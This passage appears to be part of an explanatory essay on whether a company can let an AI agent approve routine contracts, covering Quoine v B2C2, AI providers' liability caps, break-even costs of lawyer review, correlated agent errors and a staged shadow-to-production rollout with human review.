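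A company may not be able to undo a contract its agent accepted by claiming a mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), automated programs on a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange traded at about 250 times the market price after a technical fault. The exchange reversed the trades, and Singapore's Court of Appeal held that this was a breach of contract. To decide whether one side had known about the mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software. Those programs followed fixed rules, but the court's approach is harder to apply to a language model, which can accept a term its programmers never considered.

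### What the software provider will pay

Under standard terms, the supplier is unlikely to recover its loss from the company that provided the model. In their 2025 business terms, OpenAI and Anthropic made customers responsible for deciding whether the output suited their purpose and whether a person should review it. Both companies also generally limited their liability to the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months.

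Suppose the payroll supplier pays its provider $30,000 a year and the agent approves a contract that costs the supplier $2 million. Even if the supplier proved that the provider was at fault, a cap of that kind would limit its recovery to $30,000, or 1.5% of the loss. A specialist legal-software company may offer better terms, so the supplier should read the provider's liability clause as carefully as it reads a customer's.

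A provider can also restrict what the agent does. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including law, without human review. A company that wants software to approve contracts on its own should check whether its provider's current terms permit it.

### Approving routine agreements without a lawyer

One reason to let an agent approve routine agreements is the cost of having lawyers review them. Reviewing 2,000 small contracts a year at $300 each costs $600,000 and leaves lawyers less time for riskier ones. Lawyers also make mistakes. LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that human lawyers produced reliable first drafts 56.7% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the best AI tool, though the best individual lawyer reached 70%. The study tested drafting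 rather than review, so it supports agent approval only indirectly.

The break-even formula gives a better argument. If a contract can't cost the supplier more than $50,000, a $300 review pays for itself only when p is above 0.75%.

300 ÷ (0.8 × 50,000) = 0.75%

About 400 approvals without a bad clause would show that the rate of bad clauses is probably low enough for a small, capped contract, compared with 16,000 for a contract that could lose $2 million. A company can realistically collect 400. If a customer signs the supplier's template unchanged, the company hardly needs a model, because an ordinary program can confirm that the text is identical to the version a lawyer approved.

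The main argument against letting an agent approve routine agreements alone is that somebody has to decide which agreements are routine. The payroll contract looks routine because it has only two short edits to the supplier's own template, one of which replaced a single word. Many NDAs, which seem an obvious place to start, have no liability cap, so the maximum loss isn't $50,000 or any other fixed sum. If the agent decides what counts as routine, a single misreading can lead it both to approve a bad contract and to skip a lawyer's review.

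An agent's mistakes can also spread further than those of a tired lawyer who misses a clause in one contract, because the agent may miss the same clause in every contract that contains it. Customers who discover which wording the agent accepts can use it again. Once lawyers stop reading a category of contract, they no longer notice when the agent begins to fail on it.

The case for letting an agent approve contracts on its own is stronger for unchanged templates and small contracts with a firm liability cap than for contracts the other side has edited. The supplier could use a program to identify routine contracts by template version, size of the cap, governing law and a short list of permitted edits. The supplier would also have to count these contracts towards its limit on total exposure.

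Shahid and colleagues describe a gradual way to introduce such an agent. In "shadow" mode, the system records the agent's decisions but nobody acts on them. In "trial" mode, a person reviews every decision before it takes effect, and in "production" mode a person may review only some. The supplier's lawyers already read its small contracts, so the supplier could run the agent in shadow mode on the next 400 and compare its decisions with theirs at little extra cost. If the supplier then let the agent approve these contracts alone, it would have to keep planting bad clauses to test the agent, and return to full review whenever the model or the template changed.
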